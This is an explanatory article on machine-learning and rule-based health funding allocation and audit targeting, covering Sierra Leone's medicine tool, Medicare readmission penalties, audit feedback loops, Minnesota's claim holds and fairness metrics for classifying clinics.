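Field visits also changed the researchers' view of which facilities to prioritise. They had wondered whether to favour rural clinics or to prevent larger facilities from running out of medicine. They found that small clinics were often unreliable or closed, so patients travelled to the larger ones when they urgently needed care. Supplying the facilities patients already use makes sense in the short run, but a small clinic that never has medicine is unlikely to win its patients back.

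Local officials feared that the tool would replace them or that they would be blamed for its mistakes. The team made the software look like the existing spreadsheet, trained staff in person and let officials override any recommendation.

### How much the Sierra Leone system helped

The team reported the results in *Nature* in April 2026. The government first introduced the tool in five of the country's 16 districts, leaving others for comparison. Consumption of the allocated products rose by an estimated 19 percent in the districts with the tool, according to the abstract published with *Data from: Improving access to essential medicines via decision-aware machine learning* (2026).

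The estimate comes from synthetic difference-in-differences. Ordinary difference-in-differences subtracts the change in places without the tool from the change in places with it. The synthetic version weights the places without the tool so that their combined trend before the rollout closely matches the trend in the places that later got it. It also gives more weight to the earlier periods that best predict later ones. For example, if consumption rose from 100 to 125 with the tool and from 100 to 106 in the weighted comparison, the estimated effect would be 19.

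This removes the effect of events that hit the whole country alike, such as a nationwide power cut, but not of events that happened only in the pilot districts. With only five districts, one unusual district could also change the result. Because the national stock is limited, extra medicine for the pilot districts may have come out of deliveries to the others. If so, consumption in the comparison districts would have fallen and the 19 percent would be too high.

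Penn Today reports that consumption rose by 32 percent at facilities that served poorer, more remote people and had often run out of stock. This suggests that the tool narrowed the gap, but a larger percentage rise from a lower starting point can still add fewer doses. For example, a 32 percent rise from 50 doses adds 16, while a 15 percent rise from 200 adds 30. The gap in doses per person would be a better test.

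Consumption is also only a proxy for access. It measures how much medicine a facility recorded giving out, not whether patients needed it, took it or recovered. If the project led staff to fill in their forms more carefully, recorded consumption could rise without any more treatment. The published data on products outside the tool's allocations should help researchers check this, because better form-filling would probably raise those figures too. At a clinic that used to run out of medicine, though, higher consumption probably means more people got treatment. The country has 717 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births, and the reported results don't show whether fewer mothers died.

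The government has since extended the tool nationwide, and it now covers more than 70 products and an estimated 2 million women and young children. The server costs $30 a month, not including the researchers' years of development work or the weeks they spent training officials. Allocating supplies well also doesn't guarantee their delivery. The charity Concern reports in *Last-mile Health Supply Chains in Sierra Leone* (2026) that poor roads, heavy rain and weak coordination still delay supplies to remote facilities.

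The tool forecasts quantities rather than labelling clinics, but much of its method would also suit an agency that uses labels. A classifier's developers could give more weight to training cases near the funding cut-off, where an error changes which clinics are funded, and less to clinics that are certain to pass or fail. They could use a population-based estimate where a clinic has few claims. The agency could also introduce the labels in a few regions first to measure their effect.

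Safety-net labels would be harder to check than medicine forecasts. Records soon show how much medicine patients used, at least where stocks last, but no later record shows whether a clinic deserved its label. Money is also more flexible than medicine. A hospital can put extra money in the bank, while a clinic can do little with a box of oxytocin, a drug for bleeding after childbirth, except use it or let it expire.

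### What extra relief money did for labelled hospitals

The US pandemic relief fund is a good test of what happens when a label brings money without conditions. The government based the first payments on past revenue, then gave more money to hospitals that met certain thresholds. A hospital counted as a safety-net hospital if it had at least $25,000 of uncompensated care per bed, a disproportionate-share percentage of at least 20.2 and a profit margin below 3 percent. It counted as "high-impact" if it met any one of three criteria based on COVID-19 cases, such as having 161 cases by 10 June 2020.

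These cut-offs were harsh on hospitals that just missed them, but they help researchers study the effects of the funding. Hospitals just above and below a cut-off should be much alike, so later differences between them are probably due to the money. Jason Buxbaum's *Enhanced COVID-19 Provider Relief, Hospital Finances, and Care for Medicare Inpatients* compares 555 hospitals near the cut-offs, weighted so that the two groups had similar finances, size and patients before the pandemic. The 311 that qualified for one or both kinds of extra funding received $15.4 million in relief on average, and the other 244 received $7.0 million.

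| Change from 2018–2019 to 2020 | Extra relief | Basic relief |
|---|---|---|
| Operating revenue | +6.1% | +4.5% |
| Total costs | +4.6% | +4.5% |
| Workforce costs | +3.1% | +3.2% |
| Operating margin | +1.6 points | +0.2 points |

The hospitals with extra relief spent no more than the others, so their margins rose by 1.4 percentage points more. They also ended 2020 with a slightly better ratio of assets to debts. The difference in margins had disappeared by 2021. Buxbaum detected no difference in staffing or in Medicare patients' admissions, use of ventilators and dialysis, or deaths in hospital.

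The finding about money is more certain than the finding about patients. The care data cover only people in traditional Medicare, who account for 20 to 25 percent of patient days at a typical hospital. The estimate for deaths ranges from about 11 fewer per hospital to about 6 more, so a worthwhile benefit is still possible. Some results also depended on the weighting, and without it the extra money was associated with fewer deaths. Buxbaum did not examine whether poor or Black patients gained more than others.

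Hospitals may have had good reasons to save the money. It was a one-time payment, and staff and equipment were sometimes unavailable at any price. Money that keeps a financially weak hospital from closing also helps its patients. But Congress meant the money both to compensate hospitals for lost income and to help them respond to the virus, and the study found evidence only of the first.

An agency that wants a label to change care can therefore attach conditions to the money. Buxbaum suggests requiring hospitals to share scarce supplies, paying them to keep empty beds ready, as Germany did, or making loans that become grants if a hospital's finances collapse. The agency also needs to check the data behind the label. A government audit found that obvious errors in hospitals' cost reports had led to $75 million in overpayments.

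### Readmission penalties and peer groups

A label can also determine which hospitals an agency compares with one another. Since October 2012, Medicare has cut payments to hospitals whose patients return too often within 30 days of leaving. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, calculates an excess readmission ratio for each of six conditions and operations, such as heart failure and hip or knee replacement. The ratio is the hospital's predicted readmissions divided by the number expected at an average hospital with similar patients, so 1.03 means 3 percent more than expected.

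At first, any ratio above 1.0 counted towards a penalty if the hospital had treated at least 25 patients for that condition. The calculation adjusts for patients' ages and illnesses but not for poverty. Patients who lack money, transport or help at home may return to hospital even after good care. Penalties fell most heavily on hospitals with many poor patients. SGIM's *Social Risk and Equity in Medicare's Mandatory Value-Based Payment Programs* (2021), a statement from a US society of physicians, describes a "Reverse Robin Hood" effect, in which such schemes move money from these hospitals to richer ones.

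Congress changed the rule starting in fiscal year 2019. CMS now sorts hospitals into five peer groups by their share of stays for dual-eligible patients, who have both Medicare and full Medicaid benefits, and compares each hospital's ratio with the median of its group. A hospital with a ratio of 1.03 in a group whose median is 1.04 no longer counts as having excess readmissions. A hospital with a ratio of 0.99 now counts as having them if its group's median is 0.98, even though it is better than the national standard.

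McCarthy, Vaduganathan and colleagues (2019) applied both rules to the same 3,173 hospitals, using four of the conditions, in *Association of the New Peer Group–Stratified Method With the Reclassification of Penalty Status*. Among the fifth of hospitals with the most dual-eligible patients, the share facing a penalty fell from 91.6 to 77.6 percent. Among the other hospitals it fell from 75.9 to 74.4 percent, so most of the gap between the two groups disappeared. The hospitals that escaped a penalty had a median of 65 beds, compared with 176 for those that faced one under both rules.

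The amounts were much smaller than these percentages suggest. Between 2018 and 2019, the median penalty in the poorest group fell from 0.46 to 0.28 percent of Medicare payments. For a hospital receiving $50 million in such payments, the penalty would fall from $230,000 to $140,000. In Healio's *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program led to shift in excess readmission penalties* (2019), another study's lead author projected that safety-net hospitals would together pay over $22 million less in 2019. *Three-Year Impact Of Stratification In The Medicare Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (2022) found that penalties fell by 0.09 percentage points at hospitals with the most dual-eligible patients and by 0.08 points at rural ones, and called the change "a modest step toward equity".

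Critics object that peer grouping excuses worse care. If all the hospitals that serve poor people have high readmission rates, a hospital in that group can avoid a penalty by having a typical rate for the group. The US health department's planning office, ASPE, agreed in *Social Risk Factors and Performance in Medicare's Value-Based Purchasing Program* (2020) and recommended ending peer grouping and holding every hospital to the same high standard.

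Supporters of peer groups reply that hospitals don't control most of what happens to patients after they leave. *Factors Associated With Disparities in Hospital Readmission Rates Among US Adults Dually Eligible for Medicare and Medicaid* compared patients within the same hospital. For each of three conditions, dual-eligible patients had higher readmission rates than others at more than 97 percent of hospitals, after adjustment for illness. The median difference for heart attacks was 1.00 percentage point, which fell to 0.87 after the researchers also adjusted for state policies, local health services and social conditions. The problem is therefore not confined to bad hospitals, but most of the difference remains unexplained, and some of it could come from hospitals treating their poorer patients less well.

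The two sides disagree less than they seem to. ASPE wanted to end peer grouping only after hospitals with many poor patients had other protection, such as extra payments and an adjustment for disability. CMS could address much of the objection now by publishing each hospital's results against the national standard and using peer groups only to set penalties. Patients could then see how often a hospital's patients are readmitted, and the hospital wouldn't lose money for admitting poor people.

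Peer groups correct for only one difference between hospitals. About half of Medicare's members now choose private Medicare Advantage plans, which tend to attract healthier people. Where these plans are popular, the patients left in traditional Medicare are sicker in ways that the records don't fully show, and the penalties have been based only on those patients. Chopra, Ryan and Hoffman (2026), in *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Penalties for Hospitals With High Medicare Advantage Penetration*, estimate that correcting for this would shift $284 million to $297 million a year between hospitals, about four times as much as the move to peer groups did. Their estimate assumes they adequately controlled for differences in hospital quality. Grouping hospitals by their dual-eligible share barely changed the estimate.

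Chopra and colleagues also note that the boundaries between peer groups are rather arbitrary. In 2019 the poorest group began at 30.98 percent dual-eligible stays, so a hospital at 30.9 percent had to meet the standard of a better-off group. CMS could reduce this effect by comparing each hospital with the hundred or so hospitals with the most similar dual-eligible shares, although the present groups are easier to explain.

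Peer grouping remains in force. The current rules, given in CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, cap the penalty at 3 percent of a hospital's basic Medicare payments. They also require total payments to stay the same as they would have been without peer groups, so lower penalties for some hospitals mean higher penalties for others. In July 2026 CMS decided to add readmissions after sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to the program from fiscal year 2030 (*FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System*, 2026). Hospitals will first get two years of confidential reports showing how the change would affect their penalties.

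Medicare's penalty for infections and injuries that patients acquire in hospital still uses a simple threshold. The worst-performing quarter of hospitals lose 1 percent of their traditional Medicare payments. *Teaching and Safety-Net Hospital Penalization in the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program* found that safety-net hospitals had a 41 percent higher risk of this penalty than other hospitals. The researchers suspect this is partly because the program doesn't adjust for patients' social circumstances.

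Hospitals can do little to challenge their peer group assignment. They get 30 days to check the readmission calculations, but they can't correct the underlying claims at that stage. The regulation, as published by FindLaw, also rules out administrative or court review of a hospital's dual-eligible proportion, which determines its group.

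## Detecting and breaking feedback loops

Most funding rules rely on data that earlier funding helped to produce. For example, a clinic that received money last year hired staff, who generated the records used to allocate this year's money. This is a feedback loop, in which each allocation changes the data used for the next. Loops can arise from a clinic's capacity, inspectors' choice of whom to check, or providers' efforts to qualify for a label.

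### Visits that earn next year's money

Suppose two clinics serve communities that each need 1,000 visits a year. Clinic A delivers 900 and clinic B, which has fewer staff, delivers 600. The state can afford 1,500 visits and divides its budget in proportion to last year's visits, so A gets 60 percent. If each clinic's visits are proportional to its funding, A delivers 900 again and B delivers 600, and the gap of 300 persists every year even though the communities need the same amount of care.

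Now suppose the state divides a quarter of the budget by population need, which is the same in both communities, and the rest by past visits. Clinic A's next total is 0.75 × 900 + 0.25 × 750 = 862.5 visits, and B's is 0.75 × 600 + 0.25 × 750 = 637.5. The gap shrinks by a quarter each year, from 300 visits to 225 after one year and about 30 after eight. Both clinics move towards 750 visits, which is 250 fewer than each community needs, and only a larger budget could make up that shortfall.

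In practice, visits may not be proportional to money, because a clinic must pay rent before it sees anyone. Suppose each of the two clinics has fixed costs of $10,000, and each visit costs another $100. A budget of $170,000 still buys 1,500 visits, but the gap behaves differently.

| How the state divides the budget | Gap now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By past visits, no fixed costs | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
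| A quarter by need, no fixed costs | 300 | 225 | 169 | 127 |
| By past visits, with fixed costs | 300 | 340 | 385 | 437 |
| A quarter by need, with fixed costs | 300 | 255 | 217 | 184 |

When clinics have fixed costs, funding them by past visits widens the gap, because rent takes up a larger share of clinic B's payment. The state could prevent this by paying each clinic's fixed costs first and dividing only the remaining money in proportion to visits. The gap could close faster than the table shows if, for example, clinic A ran out of patients who wanted appointments.

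Checking a model's accuracy won't reveal this loop. In the first row of the table, a model that predicted each clinic's visits from last year's would be exactly right every year. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues set out a theory of performative prediction, in which predictions change what they predict. They showed that repeated retraining settles on a stable model, one that retraining on the resulting data would reproduce, if the data respond only weakly to the model and the training objective is mathematically well behaved. The 900–600 split is stable in this sense, so stability isn't evidence that an allocation is fair.

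The original theory also assumes that the data depend only on the model currently in use. That assumption doesn't fit health funding well, because a clinic's visits this year depend on nurses it hired and rooms it built over many years. An agency can learn more by simulating ten years of its own payment rule in a spreadsheet, starting with two clinics that have equal need but unequal staff. If the staffing gap persists or grows, the rule needs a measure of need that past funding can't influence.

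### Finding faults only where inspectors look

When an agency uses a classifier to choose which providers to inspect, it can find faults only at those providers, so the next round of training data reflects the classifier's earlier predictions.

The best-known analysis of this loop, *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), concerns police patrols. It represents a city's crime records as an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching neighbourhood. If the officer discovers a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour, which makes a return visit more likely.

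If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the officer never learns this. The long-run share of patrols depends on the starting balls and on luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. If patrols discover crime 10 percent of the time in neighbourhood A and 11 percent in B, nearly all patrols eventually go to B, although a fair division would send 47.6 percent to A.

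Crimes that residents report reduce the problem, because reports arrive wherever the officer happens to be. Ensign and colleagues derive A's long-run share of patrols:

share = (1 + *k*)/2 − √[((1 + *k*)/2)² − *k* × *s*]

Here *s* is A's share of all reported crime. *k* is the sum of the two neighbourhoods' reporting rates, multiplied by the weight of reports in the data, divided by the difference between their discovery rates, multiplied by the weight of discoveries. With no reports, *k* is zero and so is A's share. In the 10 and 11 percent example, giving reports a tenth of the weight makes *k* about 2.3 and A's share 37.6 percent. Giving them half the weight raises A's share to 46.4 percent, close to the fair figure.

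The result assumes that residents report crime at its true rate, that the records contain only counts, and that patrols don't deter anyone. Billing inspections differ because a health agency checks many clinics at once, can discard old findings, and may deter false billing by checking. A complete runaway feedback loop is therefore unlikely. But patients seldom see the bills that clinics send to a public insurer, so few can report a false one, and an agency may depend heavily on what its inspectors find.

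US fraud research has a similar problem with its labels. The health department's inspector general keeps a list of people and companies that may not bill federal health programmes, and researchers often train models to predict who is on it. Some people are on the list for abusing patients or losing a licence, which may not show up in their claims, while a dishonest provider whom nobody has investigated is labelled honest. In *Using Data Mining to Detect Health Care Fraud and Abuse*, Joudaki, Rashidian and colleagues (2015) warn that models of this kind need trustworthy labels, and say they are useful for detecting known patterns of fraud. Even if a model identified everyone on the list, this would show only that it could find the sort of provider investigators already catch.

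### What Zambia's health centres reported

Zambia's performance-based financing pilot (2012–2014) produced unusually good data for studying selective checking. The pilot paid health centres a bonus for each of nine maternal and child health services, so a centre could earn more by exaggerating its numbers. In *Using supervised learning to select audit targets in performance-based financing in health*, Grover, Bauhoff and Friedman (2019) compared reported services with paper records at 140 centres, 105 of them in pilot districts. They counted a centre as over-reporting in any quarter of 2013 when its reported figures implied a bonus at least 10 percent too high.

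The survey team checked every centre in the sample, so the results can show what a narrower search would have missed. In the first quarter, 26 centres over-reported. If inspectors had returned only to those 26 in the third quarter, they would have found 11 over-reporters, a success rate of 42 percent, compared with about 23 percent for random visits. They would have missed 21 of the 32 centres that over-reported that quarter, but anyone who looked only at the success rate would conclude that the targeting worked well.

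Grover and colleagues also trained a random forest to identify over-reporters. They report that it was 86.6 percent accurate in the first quarter, compared with 18.8 percent for random sampling, and 77 to 89 percent accurate in later quarters. These figures greatly overstate the advantage of machine learning, for two reasons.

The first problem is leakage. The model's inputs included the verified service counts, which an agency gets only by visiting the centre, and the target was calculated from the difference between reported and verified counts. An agency can't use a model that requires inspection results to choose which centres to inspect, and the study doesn't report how well the random forest would do without the verified counts.

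The comparison also mixes two measures. The figure for random sampling is the share of visited centres that over-reported, while the model's accuracy also counts honest centres labelled correctly. A rule that labelled every centre honest would have been 81.4 percent accurate in the first quarter and 80.0 percent accurate in the fourth, when the random forest was only 77.3 percent accurate.

The estimated savings have the same weakness. The paper estimates that targeting would cut the net cost of verifying a centre from $2,039 to $728, but the whole difference comes from extra fines on centres caught over-reporting. If a realistic model caught fewer of them, the saving would shrink. The study provides much stronger evidence that over-reporting tends to persist at the same centres than that a classifier can predict it.

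### Changing the data to get the label

Providers also respond to the rules that decide their income. Suppose a state pays a supplement to clinics where at least half of patients have low incomes, and a clinic has 1,000 patients, 460 of them recorded as poor. It could qualify in several ways:

- enrol 80 more low-income patients, giving 540 out of 1,080
- turn away 80 better-off patients, leaving 460 out of 920
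- ask existing patients about their incomes and discover 40 more who are poor, giving 500 out of 1,000
- merge with a clinic that already has the label, if the law lets the combined organisation keep it

The classifier would label the clinic as qualifying in every case, but only the first adds care for poor patients. The third makes the records more accurate and may be honest. Paying for each low-income patient, instead of for reaching a percentage, would remove the reason to turn better-off patients away.

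Researchers have measured one kind of response, upcoding, in which a provider or insurer records diagnoses that bring higher payments. Medicare pays private plans more for members whose records show more illness. In *Upcoding* (2020), Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton estimated that people's risk scores were 6 to 16 percent higher in these plans than they would have been in traditional Medicare. Some of the extra diagnoses may be real illnesses that traditional Medicare didn't record, but either way, recorded illness isn't comparable across the two systems.

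Strategic classification, a theory that Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2016, treats this as a game. The agency announces a rule, and each provider decides whether a better label is worth the money and effort of changing its data. The agency therefore tries to choose a rule that will still work after providers respond. The basic version assumes that providers know the rule, that the agency knows how much money and effort the changes take, and that changing the data doesn't change a provider's true category.

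Health funding meets these conditions only partly. Large hospitals can study a published formula and hire coding consultants, while a two-doctor clinic may not know how its score is calculated. The last condition fails when a clinic really does enrol more poor patients. The theory still helps in thinking about countermeasures. Suppose better coding adds 5 points to the scores of large clinics, and the state raises its cut-off from 50 to 55 to stay within budget. A small clinic with a true score of 52 would lose its payment because the large clinics had improved their coding.

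Analysts can look for strategic responses by counting the clinics just below and just above the cut-off. If the cut-off is 50, and 8 clinics score between 49 and 50 while 30 score between 50 and 51, some of the 30 have probably adjusted their data or their patient mix to qualify. Analysts can then check whether the clinics just above the cut-off have more poor patients than before the rule began, or only fewer better-off ones.

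### Payment holds in Minnesota

Minnesota has used automated checks to decide which providers of care for low-income and disabled people to pay and which to investigate. In October 2025 it announced that Optum, a division of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, would examine claims for 14 Medicaid services before the state paid them. The services include personal care, autism therapy and transport to medical appointments.

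The state had good reason to act. Officials had closed one of the services, which helped people find and keep housing, because fraud in it was so common. Minnesota Reformer's *DHS abruptly delayed all payments to providers of 14 Medicaid services* (2026) reports that a former federal prosecutor suspected at least $9 billion of fraudulent payments across the 14 services since 2018. In *House Human Services Committee Hearing*, Connolly (2026), who runs the state's Medicaid programme, argued for checking claims before paying them: "The less we pay and chase, the better."

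On 30 December 2025 the state suspended every payment for these services, including payments for claims that no test had flagged, to give Optum and officials time to review the claims. Providers had expected delays only for suspicious claims. One home care agency with 45 clients could not promise its staff their wages, and some stopped coming to work. Another was waiting for more than $200,000 in payments. Payments resumed in mid-January, but many providers waited longer, and the state now pays claims two weeks later than it used to.

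Officials process about 100,000 claims every two weeks and denied just over 70 in the first cycle of checks, none of them for fraud, according to Minnesota Reformer (2026). The department's head expected to catch more as the system matured. Optum's *Minnesota Payment Integrity* (2026) credits the project with more than $165 million in avoided costs, because inappropriate billing fell between the third and fourth quarters of 2025. The announcement may have deterred some false claims, but the screening itself could not have caused the fall, because Optum delivered its first analysis of unpaid claims on 31 December.

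The state and Optum call the process "AI-enabled". Optum used AI to help turn the state's written policies into database queries, which its analysts then reviewed. Most of the 192 tests it had run by January appear to be queries of this kind rather than predictions from a trained classifier. In one January run, 28 tests flagged 12,281 lines of claims worth $2.7 million, and autism therapy accounted for about four fifths of the money.

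Connolly said more than 90 percent of past autism therapy claims didn't clearly match the state's policies, but this didn't necessarily mean fraud. Some providers might not know how to file claims correctly, and some flags might be wrong. Parts of the industry were under serious suspicion, and state and federal authorities raided several autism providers in October 2026. But a test that flags nine claims in ten does little to distinguish dishonest providers from badly trained ones.

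The state's method of refining its tests could also create a selective-checking loop. In the process that Connolly describes, officials review flagged claims individually and use what they learn to improve the analysis. They aim to release unflagged claims in the next payment cycle. If they don't also check some unflagged claims, they will learn about false alarms but not about the fraud their tests miss. Mathauer and Oranje also warn that closer surveillance through machine-learned claims review may create a culture of fault-finding and make providers distrust the payer.

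### From a suspicion to a reason for withholding money

The federal government meanwhile held back Medicaid money from Minnesota. KFF's *Pauses in Federal Medicaid Funding for Minnesota* (2026) puts the total paused between February and July 2026 at $549.7 million, of which the state contests $519.2 million. These pauses reduce the state's funds but don't directly stop payments to providers. Mehmet Oz, who heads CMS, said the government would return the money if Minnesota could show it had been well spent. In April, a federal court declined to block one of the pauses, according to Georgetown CCF's *Minnesota Medicaid Fraud Timeline* (2026).

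In its letter of 21 July, CMS (2026) linked $195.7 million to providers it considered high-risk "based on historical billing and CMS data analytics". But in FOX 9's *Trump administration defers $200M in Medicaid payments to Minnesota over fraud concerns*, Oz attributes about $42 million of the paused money to nearly 870 providers that analytics had flagged. He says most of the money was for claims from providers that Minnesota had recently removed from Medicaid.

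Minnesota had removed those providers during a review prompted by a CMS threat to withhold $2 billion. The state made about 5,600 providers of high-risk services prove again that they met Medicaid's requirements. Minnesota DHS's *Corrective Action Plan (CAP) Timeline* (2026) reports that 3,411 failed. Most had incomplete paperwork, lacked documents or failed a site visit, and the state referred 59 of them, or 1.7 percent, to its inspector general. So a high-risk label led to extra checks, the checks produced thousands of failures, and the federal government treated the failures as a reason to withhold more money.

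Many of the failures were temporary. By 30 October, 3,896 providers had passed, 852 were appealing and 709 had failed with no appeal left. Some of those 709 may be fraudulent, but failing the review doesn't establish that. Minnesota says that CMS has refused to disclose how it identified the 870 flagged providers, so the state can't investigate them or stop their payments. CMS may fear that publishing its methods would help dishonest providers avoid detection. The state gave the same reason for censoring parts of Optum's findings. CMS could reduce that risk by giving the names and evidence to state investigators in confidence.

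Georgetown CCF's *CMS Quietly Releases Medicaid State Improper Payment Rates for 2025* (2026) reports that a broader federal audit found 97.8 percent of Minnesota's Medicaid payments to be proper. Minnesota DHS's *News from DHS for January 2026* (2026) gives the national error rate as 6.1 percent, about three times Minnesota's. This doesn't refute the concerns about the 14 services, because the error rate for all of Medicaid can be low even if a few programmes have very high rates, and a false claim can have perfect paperwork. A random audit of each high-risk service would be much more informative.

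### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy for selective checking is to choose some providers at random. Suppose an agency makes 100 inspections a year and switches 20 of them from past offenders to random providers. At the success rates from Zambia's third quarter, it would find about four fewer over-reporters, but it would learn about providers that nobody suspects. If 20 percent of providers over-report, an estimate of that rate from 20 visits would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so the agency would need to pool several years of results.

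Inspections also cost money. Zambia's one-off external check cost 1.5 percent of the pilot's $15 million budget, while similar checks in Benin cost about 30 cents for every dollar of bonuses. An agency can learn more from each visit by weighting its findings. A fault at a clinic that had a one-in-ten chance of inspection should count ten times as much as one at a clinic certain to be inspected, because the first clinic represents about ten like it. This works only if every clinic has some chance of inspection. Ensign and colleagues show that suitable changes to a model's inputs can prevent runaway feedback and let the model learn the true rates.

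For the capacity loop, the agency needs evidence of need from outside the payment system, such as household surveys, school dental checks or the population estimates that Sierra Leone used for clinics with poor records. Surveys are expensive and soon go out of date, and they may include too few people from a small town to estimate its needs reliably. The agency could start by using them to divide a quarter of the budget, as in the two-clinic example, and increase the share as the data improve.

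A cap on yearly changes protects clinics from sudden mistakes but prolongs old inequalities. Suppose the state in the two-clinic example without fixed costs decided to fund clinics by need alone. It could move both clinics to 750 visits in one year. If it limited clinic A's loss to 5 percent a year, the move would take four years, and clinic B's community would miss about 190 visits in that time. Letting clinics gain faster than they lose would help only if the state had extra money to pay for the difference.

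A holdout group is a randomly chosen set of cases in which the agency ignores the model's output to see what happens without the model. For fraud flags, a state could pay a random 5 percent of flagged claims on time and check them afterwards. It would learn how often the flags are wrong, and whether prompt payment prevents missed wages and lost care. If Minnesota had done this with the claims in that January run, it would have put at most about $134,000 at risk, and could have tried to recover any improper payments later. Holding out clinics from a funding scheme is harder to justify, since some deserving ones would go without. An agency that can't afford to fund every eligible clinic at once could instead draw lots to decide which ones to fund first.

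Agencies should also delay retraining until labels are final. If CMS had retrained a fraud model in June 2026 using Minnesota's 3,411 failed providers as examples of high risk, more than half of those labels would have been out of date by October. Waiting for appeals to finish would avoid this, but it gives new kinds of fraud more time to spread, which is why Joudaki and colleagues advise updating models regularly. An agency can address both concerns by acting quickly on strong evidence against a particular provider while keeping disputed cases out of the training data.

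## Measuring fairness across clinics and patients

A fairness metric compares how a classifier or payment rule treats different groups, such as urban and rural clinics, or clinics with mostly Black patients and those with mostly White patients. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) found 63 metrics, only 19 of them defined explicitly for health care. Five metrics cover most of what an agency needs when it labels providers. An allocation can pass one of the five and fail another, so the agency has to choose the one that matches its equity goal.

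### Five metrics and their goals

For each group of clinics, let N be the number of clinics, D the number that deserve the label, L the number that get it, and C the number that both deserve and get it. Let M be the money the group receives and U the group's need, measured by, for example, the number of children without a dental visit.

| Metric | What should be equal across groups | Formula | Equity goal |
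|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | Share of all clinics that get the label | L ÷ N | Each kind of community gets its share of the programme |
| Equal recall | Share of deserving clinics that get the label | C ÷ D | A deserving clinic has the same chance of help anywhere |
| Equal precision | Share of labelled clinics that deserve the label | C ÷ L | Money is equally well targeted in each group |
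| Calibration | Share of clinics with score *s* that deserve the label | D ÷ N, among clinics scoring *s* | A score means the same level of need everywhere |
| Resources per unit of need | Money for each unit of need | M ÷ U | Funding follows need |

Equal selection rates are the easiest to check, but they don't account for differences in need. *A Survey on Optimization and Machine Learning-Based Fair Decision Making in Healthcare* (Chen and Marrero, 2024) gives the example of a vaccine for a disease to which people of colour are more vulnerable. Giving every racial group the same benefit would leave people of colour with too little. Equal recall avoids this because it compares selection rates only among those who qualify. Researchers often call it equal opportunity, a term from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016).

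Selection rates have the advantage of not depending on the training labels. Recall, precision and calibration are all calculated as if the recorded labels were correct, so they can't be used to find deserving clinics that officials left off the list. Matos and colleagues therefore recommend metrics that don't use the labels when the labels may reflect unequal access to care.

Calibration is desirable, but a poor model can easily satisfy it. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, compare this weakness to redlining, in which banks refused loans to whole neighbourhoods. Suppose 30 of the 100 clinics in a rural county deserve the label, and a model gives every clinic there a score of 0.3. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 0.5 none of the 30 deserving clinics gets the label, so an agency should check recall as well as calibration.

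England's health service funds its regional bodies based on resources per unit of need. NHS England (2025) describes its guiding principle as "equal opportunity of access for equal need" and uses a formula to estimate each area's fair share. Its allocation tables list how far each area's funding is above or below its target, as a percentage. An area with a target of £1 billion that gets £970 million is 3 percent below target. This metric can reveal unfair payments that checking the labels would miss, but only if the estimate of need is sound.

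### Counting clinics or counting patients

Each of these metrics can have a different value when calculated over clinics than over patients. Suppose 100 clinics should receive a label. Twenty are large urban clinics with 10,000 patients each, and 80 are small rural clinics with 1,000 patients each. A model correctly labels 18 of the urban clinics and 40 of the rural ones.

| | Deserving clinics | Clinics found | Patients at deserving clinics | Patients at clinics found | Recall by clinic | Recall by patient |
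|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 20 | 18 | 200,000 | 180,000 | 90% | 90% |
| Rural | 80 | 40 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 50% | 50% |
| All | 100 | 58 | 280,000 | 220,000 | 58% | 79% |

Recall by patient is the number of patients at the deserving clinics the model found, divided by the number at all deserving clinics. It is much higher than recall by clinic because the model is better at finding large clinics. Rural patients are 29 percent of patients at deserving clinics but two thirds of those at the deserving clinics the model missed, a gap that neither recall figure shows. An agency that aims to help patients should weight each clinic by the number of patients the programme is meant to serve, such as those with low incomes, and report results for each group separately.

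The payment rule can change whether urban or rural patients receive more on average. If the state divides $5.8 million equally among the 58 clinics, each gets $100,000. Averaged over all patients at deserving clinics, including those the model missed, that is $9 per urban patient and $50 per rural patient. If the state instead pays clinics by their number of patients, the averages are about $24 for urban patients and $13 for rural ones. Even under the equal split, half of these rural patients attend clinics that get nothing.

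These percentages are also unreliable for small groups. Matos and colleagues found that studies rarely report confidence intervals for fairness metrics. In this example, the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 70 to 97 percent for urban recall and 39 to 61 percent for rural recall, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But if a state had only four deserving clinics on tribal land and the model found three, the interval would be about 30 to 95 percent, and the state would learn more by examining the clinic the model missed than by comparing percentages.

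### Why a classifier can't equalise everything

A classifier with equal recall and equal precision in two groups may still make another kind of error more often in one of them. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why with an identity that holds for any classifier:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of the group that deserves the label. PPV, or positive predictive value, is another name for precision. FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of deserving clinics that the classifier misses, so 1 − FNR is recall. FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of undeserving clinics that get the label. If two groups have the same precision and recall but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the classifier produces no false positives.

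Suppose precision is 0.9 and recall is 0.8 in two groups with base rates of 50 and 10 percent.

| | Clinics | Deserving | Found | Undeserving | False alarms | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90 | 45 | 36 | 45 | 4 | 8.9% |
| Group B | 450 | 45 | 36 | 405 | 4 | 1.0% |

In each group, the classifier correctly labels 36 clinics as deserving and wrongly labels four undeserving clinics as deserving. The false-positive rates differ only because group B has nine times as many undeserving clinics as group A. To raise group B's rate to match group A's 8.9 percent, the state would have to label 36 undeserving clinics in group B as deserving instead of four, which would reduce precision in that group from 90 to 50 percent.

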